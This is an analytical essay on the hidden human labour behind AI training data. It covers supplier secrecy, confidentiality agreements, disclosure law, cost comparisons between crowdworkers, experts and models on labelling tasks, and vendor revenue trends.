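Companies' refusal to name their suppliers is better evidence for the critics than their use of contractors, which may be ordinary. In 2025, according to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta all declined to say which human annotation services they had used for their models. This secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to check how the contractors treat their workers.

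Companies do have a commercial reason for this secrecy, and one episode suggests that they take it seriously. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google quickly said it would cut ties with Scale, reportedly so that Meta couldn't learn its strategy and priorities. Google had been spending about $150 million with Scale. A company that gives up a supplier of that size probably does believe that a list of annotation tasks would tell a rival something valuable. (It may also have disliked the idea of paying a competitor.)

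Scale's own structure is harder to explain as a way to protect secrets. In 2022 it sold data to clients as Scale and recruited workers as Remotasks, and neither website made the link clear. Fairwork confirmed that projects sold by Scale went to more than 240,000 workers in over 90 countries, though Scale barely mentioned these workers on its client site. Scale said that a separate site made things clearer for workers. That could well be true of instructions and payments, but it doesn't explain why Scale told clients so little on their site about who did the work.

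Secrecy also varies by audience. The industry is open about its workers when it wants to sell their labour or recruit them. Amazon advertised its 500,000 Mechanical Turk contractors to cloud customers, and vendors post thousands of vacancies in public. People who use the finished chatbot hear the least about these workers, as do some businesses. The Left (2024), a group in the European Parliament, reports that small firms often use microwork indirectly, through digital or AI services they buy. A bakery with a chatbot on its website, for example, has probably never heard of the annotators, so it isn't deliberately hiding them.

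### What confidentiality agreements protect

Casilli lists reasons for confidentiality that range from protecting products to preventing organising, and these would lead to rules of different scope. To protect an unreleased product, a company needs workers not to discuss the task or the client until the release. To stop workers from coordinating their answers, it needs even less secrecy.

A client has good reason to forbid workers from discussing a picture until everyone has labelled it. Suppose five people label the same picture, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the client accepts the majority's answer. The majority is right 94 per cent of the time if they work independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if four of them copy the fifth. When they copy, the client will also see perfect agreement and think the labels are excellent.

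The actual rules go much further than a ban on comparing answers. Outlier's workers must sign confidentiality agreements, and one told AlgorithmWatch that they may not even discuss who they suspect the client is. An American rater complained that her agreement "hurts resumes" because she can't describe her work to the next employer. Yang's interviewees had agreed not to disclose any information they saw, even though the datasets were already anonymous.

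Critics of the trade-secret defence reply that broad confidentiality rules benefit employers, whether or not employers intended this. A rater who is unsure what she may say will probably say nothing, even about her pay. One Egyptian participant in DiPLab's focus groups said that workers who complained together about a cut in rates "took a ban". If true, this is direct evidence that a platform punished collective action, but it is one person's account, and the platform may have given another reason for the ban.

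Project code names mostly hide the client from the worker. Outlier has used Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, among others. A code name protects the client's plans and can improve the data, since a rater who knew she was judging Google's model might score it higher or lower for that reason. But it also stops her from refusing work she objects to. A Mechanical Turk worker who had labelled satellite images told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she would love to know what the images were for. In its standard, Fairwork asks platforms to encourage clients to tell workers the purpose of a task, and in 2022 it could not verify that Scale or Remotasks did so.

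### Contractors, statistics and short paragraphs

Contractor status keeps people out of the employee numbers that companies publish. It also spares the vendor from paying a minimum wage or overtime under American law, which is reason enough to use it. But it can't explain why most of the workers in the American survey are out of sight, because about four in five respondents were employees. They were employed by other companies, so Google's headcount would leave them out whether they were employees or contractors.

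Official statistics miss many data workers, even though nobody intends to hide them. Nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had another job, and almost two-thirds of those jobs were full-time. A census that asks for a person's main occupation would record a teacher who spends her evenings on Clickworker as a teacher. Egypt's 2025 labour law has no explicit category for platform work, so the authorities have little reason to count it. Raymond and colleagues recommend measuring data work in the census and other official statistics, which would help more with this problem than disclosure by companies.

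Developers choose more deliberately what to include in the reports they publish with their models. Chalkidis thinks the omission of human feedback from recent reports raises serious questions about "labor obfuscation". Anthropic writes briefly that data workers choose between its model's answers, which a company wouldn't do if it wanted readers to believe no people were involved. But these short statements don't include how many workers there were or what they earned.

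The strongest evidence of concealment is that companies deliberately withhold the names of suppliers, the nature of projects and the terms of the work, for commercial reasons that are at least partly genuine. There is much less evidence, outside alleged frauds such as Nate, that they try to make the public believe there are no workers. A third possibility, harder to prove and perhaps more common, is that a company finds the workers' obscurity useful and does nothing to end it.

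### What companies have to disclose

California's training data law and the EU's AI Act, which requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models, both deal with where data came from. Neither requires developers to disclose how many people labelled the data or what they earned.

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer, because it requires platforms to tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly work through them, and those people's average weekly hours and income. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The figures won't automatically be public and won't cover annotators in Cairo or Nairobi, but they could be the first official counts of some European data workers.

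Supply-chain laws make large companies look for abuses among their suppliers. Silva expects the EU's due-diligence directive to cover the big technology companies, although lawmakers have weakened it. A company could comply by investigating a vendor without publishing what the vendor's workers are paid.

Some voluntary standards are stricter. The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, has guidelines for buying data work, and Fairwork scores platforms on pay, contracts and the right to organise. AWU-CWA and TechEquity wrote in 2025 that no major technology company had put the recommended policies into practice. That is a little harsh, since Google has adopted guidelines for sourcing data work ethically and Microsoft has assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain, but outsiders can't check what either company has changed as a result.

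Fairwork had scored only four of the suppliers on Silva's list, all below five out of ten. Two of them guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen told SOMO that it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum everywhere. Scale called Fairwork's method "overly subjective" and said its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum. The two companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing the total hours people worked, including unpaid time, and the lowest pay rate in each country. Competitors would learn far less from those numbers than from a breakdown by subject, which might well reveal what a developer plans for its next model.

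## Is human labelling shrinking as models check themselves?

Developers do not have to pay people for data work that a model can do. They have used models to rank, label and check training data since at least 2022, which has changed what they need people for.

### How a model takes over an annotator's task

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early method for training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. The researchers started with a model that human rankings had already taught to be helpful. When it gave a harmful answer, such as instructions for reading a neighbour's email, they had it criticise the answer using a written principle (for example, not to help with anything illegal) and then rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. The new model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model picked the one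 in each pair that fitted a principle better. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model, just as RLHF uses contractors' rankings.

People wrote the principles and 42,496 of the hostile requests. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied about 43 per cent of the total. But the researchers could add more model comparisons for the price of the compute, and they could change what counted as harmful by editing a sentence in the principles. A team relying on contractors would have had to brief them again and collect new comparisons.

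A model can also produce labelled examples. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 a set of 30 labelled sentences from German restaurant reviews. They had it label another 1,000 sentences five times and kept the labels that most runs produced. People still had to choose the categories, such as food, service and price, and write the guidelines. Two experts also labelled 924 test sentences, which were needed to judge how good the model's labels were.

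With verifiable rewards, people still have to make the problems, the tests and, for agents, the practice environments. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Building these environments is closer to software engineering than to annotation, so a developer that buys environments instead of rankings may pay fewer annotators and more programmers.

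When a model grades answers against a rubric, a careful developer has the rubric's author compare a sample of the model's grades with her own. Leaving that comparison to a model is risky, because models can favour work like their own. On the harder of two tasks in the restaurant study, Gemma scored 65.6 when its prompt contained examples labelled by Gemma and 63.4 when an expert had labelled them. Every other system the researchers tried on that task did better with the expert's labels, so a developer who tested only on Gemma would have thought Gemma's labels were better than the expert's.

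### What a label costs

Donhauser and colleagues also compared costs. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had three of them label each sentence. For the self-hosted model, they assumed 10,000 tokens a sentence at up to 25 cents per million. They priced GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial frontier model, but didn't run it. The scores in the table are out of 100 and are for a Llama model trained on each set of labels. In the easier task, annotators chose a category and a sentiment. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that carried it.

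| Who labelled | Cost per sentence | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowdworkers | £0.41 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Three students | Course credit | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, self-hosted | At most $0.0025 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About $0.36 | Not run | Not run |
| One expert | Several hours in total | 86.4 | 71.5 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the three crowdworkers cost about 53 cents, over 200 times as much as Gemma but only one and a half times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro. So whether models are "far cheaper than people" depends heavily on which model the buyer needs.

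It also depends on volume. For 1,000 sentences, replacing the crowd with Gemma saves about $530, and the experts' time on guidelines and test sentences could easily cost more than that. For a million sentences, it saves about $530,000.

On the easier task the source of the labels hardly mattered, so a buyer would have little reason to pay for crowd labels. On the harder one the expert's labels gave a score five points higher than Gemma's. But the test favoured the expert, because experts also decided which answers were correct. The expert was also revising existing labels that she or he had helped to produce, and labelling from scratch would have taken much longer.

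Gemma's five runs agreed about 90 per cent of the time on the harder task, compared with 32 per cent for the crowdworkers, yet its labels were only slightly more useful than theirs for training Llama. A developer that judged labels by agreement alone would badly overrate the model. The researchers can't rule out that some crowdworkers used a chatbot, in which case the buyer paid human rates for a model's labels.

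### Where people still do better

A second comparison is more favourable to the models. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, anyone of a certain kind, or one particular person. Each person labelled 48 of the 174 comments.

| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best person | 95.7% |
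| Best model (Kimi K3) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Average of the 20 best attentive people | 78.5% |

The best annotator made about two mistakes, but the top score among 73 people is partly luck, as is the top score among 40 models. Still, the best model scored only 89.9 per cent on the comments she labelled, so an unusually good annotator can outperform the models. Such annotators are hard to find. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers recruited as language experts, which raised the cost from $41 to $93 per 100 usable comments. Students from the local university cost $69 per 100.

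Hartmann spent far less on the models but declines to give a figure, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss and that prices leave out environmental costs. The first argument is partly convincing for commercial models, but less so for a model like Gemma, which a university can run on its own machines.

The human annotators also exposed a fault in the task. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, and the models mostly followed them, but many annotators marked it as generic, which counted as a mistake. Their feedback persuaded Hartmann to revise the categories. A developer that had used only models might never have found the fault. It doesn't explain why the models scored higher, though, because accepting the annotators' view on the three affected comments would have raised their average by only about one point.

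Models also had trouble deciding when to look something up. In one setup, GPT-5 opened the surrounding discussion for 106 comments, though only 28 needed it. It was right 84 per cent of the time when it looked and 94 per cent when it didn't. Some of the 106 comments may have been harder, and Hartmann didn't give people the same test.

Both studies used labelling tasks with a fixed set of answers, which are much simpler than reviewing a tax memo. For such tasks, a buyer has good reason to replace a large crowd with a model and a few careful people.

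### More money for human data

Most of the available figures show fast growth at the companies that sell annotators' work, which is hard to square with models simply replacing annotators. Financial documents seen by The Information put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that make foundation models. Riley reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, but that figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not revenue earned over a year.

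Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. Surge may be growing more slowly. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion but gives no source. If that figure is right, Surge grew by about 17 per cent from $1.2 billion in 2024.

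These revenues include money the companies pass on to contractors. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in six months, more than in all of last year"). Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33 per cent to 56 per cent by 2030. It would then pay contractors at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from about 67, and its revenue would have to grow by half to keep their total pay from falling.

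Some of the growth reflects higher hourly pay. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) gives an average specialist rate of $50 to $75 an hour in July 2025. Labelbox, which sells this work, predicted that elite trainers would earn $150 to $250 an hour by January 2027. This has roughly come true for advertised rates. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more, and Bianet reports rates of $150 or more. Surge's median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance has since reached $300.

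Frontier developers have largely stopped relying on low-paid people for simple labelling and now buy complex demonstrations of white-collar work, according to Rutgers University's account of a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol. The study examines what five annotation firms and their chief executives say in public about expertise. Dangol thinks the firms' plans for experts look precarious and similar to lower-paid gig work.

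Mercor's payroll shows why spending is a poor guide to headcount. Around October 2025, it paid over 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. AI for Social Impact's 2026 newsletter *Deep Dive* reports more than $2 million a day for about the same number of people, and the $4 million cited earlier would mean an even bigger rise. Unless the headcount is out of date, the average contractor is working longer, earning more per hour, or both.

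Spending on data can also rise without anyone doing more data work. The Paris start-up OOAK sells real company records for training agents, which people wrote while doing their ordinary jobs. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, reports that the company reached that $100 million rate on $3.7 million of early investment.

Data annotator has climbed LinkedIn's rankings of fast-growing jobs. That fits with rising demand, but job titles don't show how many hours people work.

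### Layoffs and empty task queues

Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team. The company was cutting generalists and planned to expand its specialist team tenfold. The layoffs are good evidence that generalist work had become less valuable to xAI, but not that the company needed less human work overall.

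The same month, Americans who rated Gemini's answers for Google's contractor GlobalLogic said they had lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions, according to AI for Social Impact. If they are right, this was a labour dispute and is weak evidence about automation. Their account doesn't establish that managers find it easier to dismiss people who complain once a model can do part of their job, though that is possible.

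The older crowd platforms have done worse. Mechanical Turk has closed, Appen lost its contract with Google, and Remotasks shut out thousands of African workers. This could be because models are taking over simple labelling, because buyers are moving to companies that vet their workers, or both. Hartmann discarded more than half of the crowdworkers, and a buyer with that experience might switch to a vetted workforce even if no model could help.

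### Spending, people, hours and capability

People arguing about whether human labelling is shrinking often confuse the number of workers, the hours they work and the money spent on labelling with a fourth quantity, the human hours needed to bring a model up to a given standard, such as preparing a company's accounts without serious errors. All four can move in different directions, as the example of a hypothetical developer shows.

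| | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 40,000 | −60% |
| Hours | 10 million | 6 million | −40% |
| Pay per hour | $20 | $75 | +275% |
| Total pay | $200m | $450m | +125% |
| New kinds of task the model learns | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Hours per new kind of task | 100,000 | 20,000 | −80% |

A vendor could truthfully report that demand has more than doubled, and a laid-off image tagger could just as truthfully say that the work has disappeared. An engineer could add that each new skill now takes a fifth of the human effort it used to.

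In the real industry, only spending is reasonably well documented, and it has risen. Simple labelling very probably takes fewer human hours per unit of capability than it used to, since a model can now do the restaurant task almost as well as people for a fraction of a cent. Nobody outside the companies knows whether total human hours have gone up or down.

### A permanent need or a passing one?

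The companies that sell human data expect the need for it to last. Mercor's chief executive argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. He also thinks that no model inherently knows how a particular company works, including its systems, policies and standards. *Surge AI*, an investor's profile by Contrary Research, argues that the role of human data work has changed at each stage of AI but never disappeared.

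They all have a financial interest in this, but the argument doesn't depend on their honesty. Companies do change their rules, and someone has to tell the model about the changes. Some questions also call for a choice, such as Labelbox's example of whether a medical chatbot should put empathy or accuracy first. A model can predict what most people would say, but its developer would still want to know whether the prediction was right.

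The argument's weak point is its assumption that needing some human judgement means needing a lot of paid data work. A hospital could settle the question about empathy in one meeting and write the answer down as a principle. An agent may learn most of a company's procedures from its records, and employees will correct the agent as part of their jobs. New tasks have always replaced old ones so far, but only over a few years in which models couldn't yet do most professional work.

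People who expect the need for human labelling to pass can point to how quickly models have caught up. When Hartmann first tried the pronoun task on GPT-3 in 2022, the results were disappointing. By late 2024, a Claude model had scored above 80 per cent on two standard measures of accuracy on the same data. While Hartmann was preparing the 2026 paper, each new batch of models pushed more people out of the top ten, until two were left. Some researchers reportedly expect practice environments to replace human feedback in some settings. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously, though it may just be adding a product.

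The weakness here is that questions about pronouns have right answers, at least once someone has written the rules. Catching up on a fixed task doesn't show that models can choose the next task, write a fair test for it and notice when the test is wrong. If they also learn to do those things reliably, very little human work may be left.

Mercor's plans fit neither forecast exactly. It expects more customers and revenue, but also a much larger margin, so it foresees paying people a smaller share of its revenue. Foody says the company spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude contractors' pay, so the comparison doesn't show that models are replacing contractors.

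Better data could settle much of this, and the most useful would be paid hours by type of task for each generation of models. The count should include work inside the developers, since a vendor's revenue can fall just because a customer hires its own annotators. The case for a lasting need gets stronger if hours keep rising after simple labelling has gone, but the need looks transitional if specialists' hours peak and then fall in one field after another, as image taggers' work seems to have done.

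Developers could also measure how often experts have to correct tests and rubrics that a model wrote. If the correction rate fell almost to zero in accounting but stayed at one in five in psychiatry, each forecast would be right about one of those fields. The most direct evidence would still come from training two models that differ only in whether they receive new human judgements, then having experts compare their work without knowing which is which.
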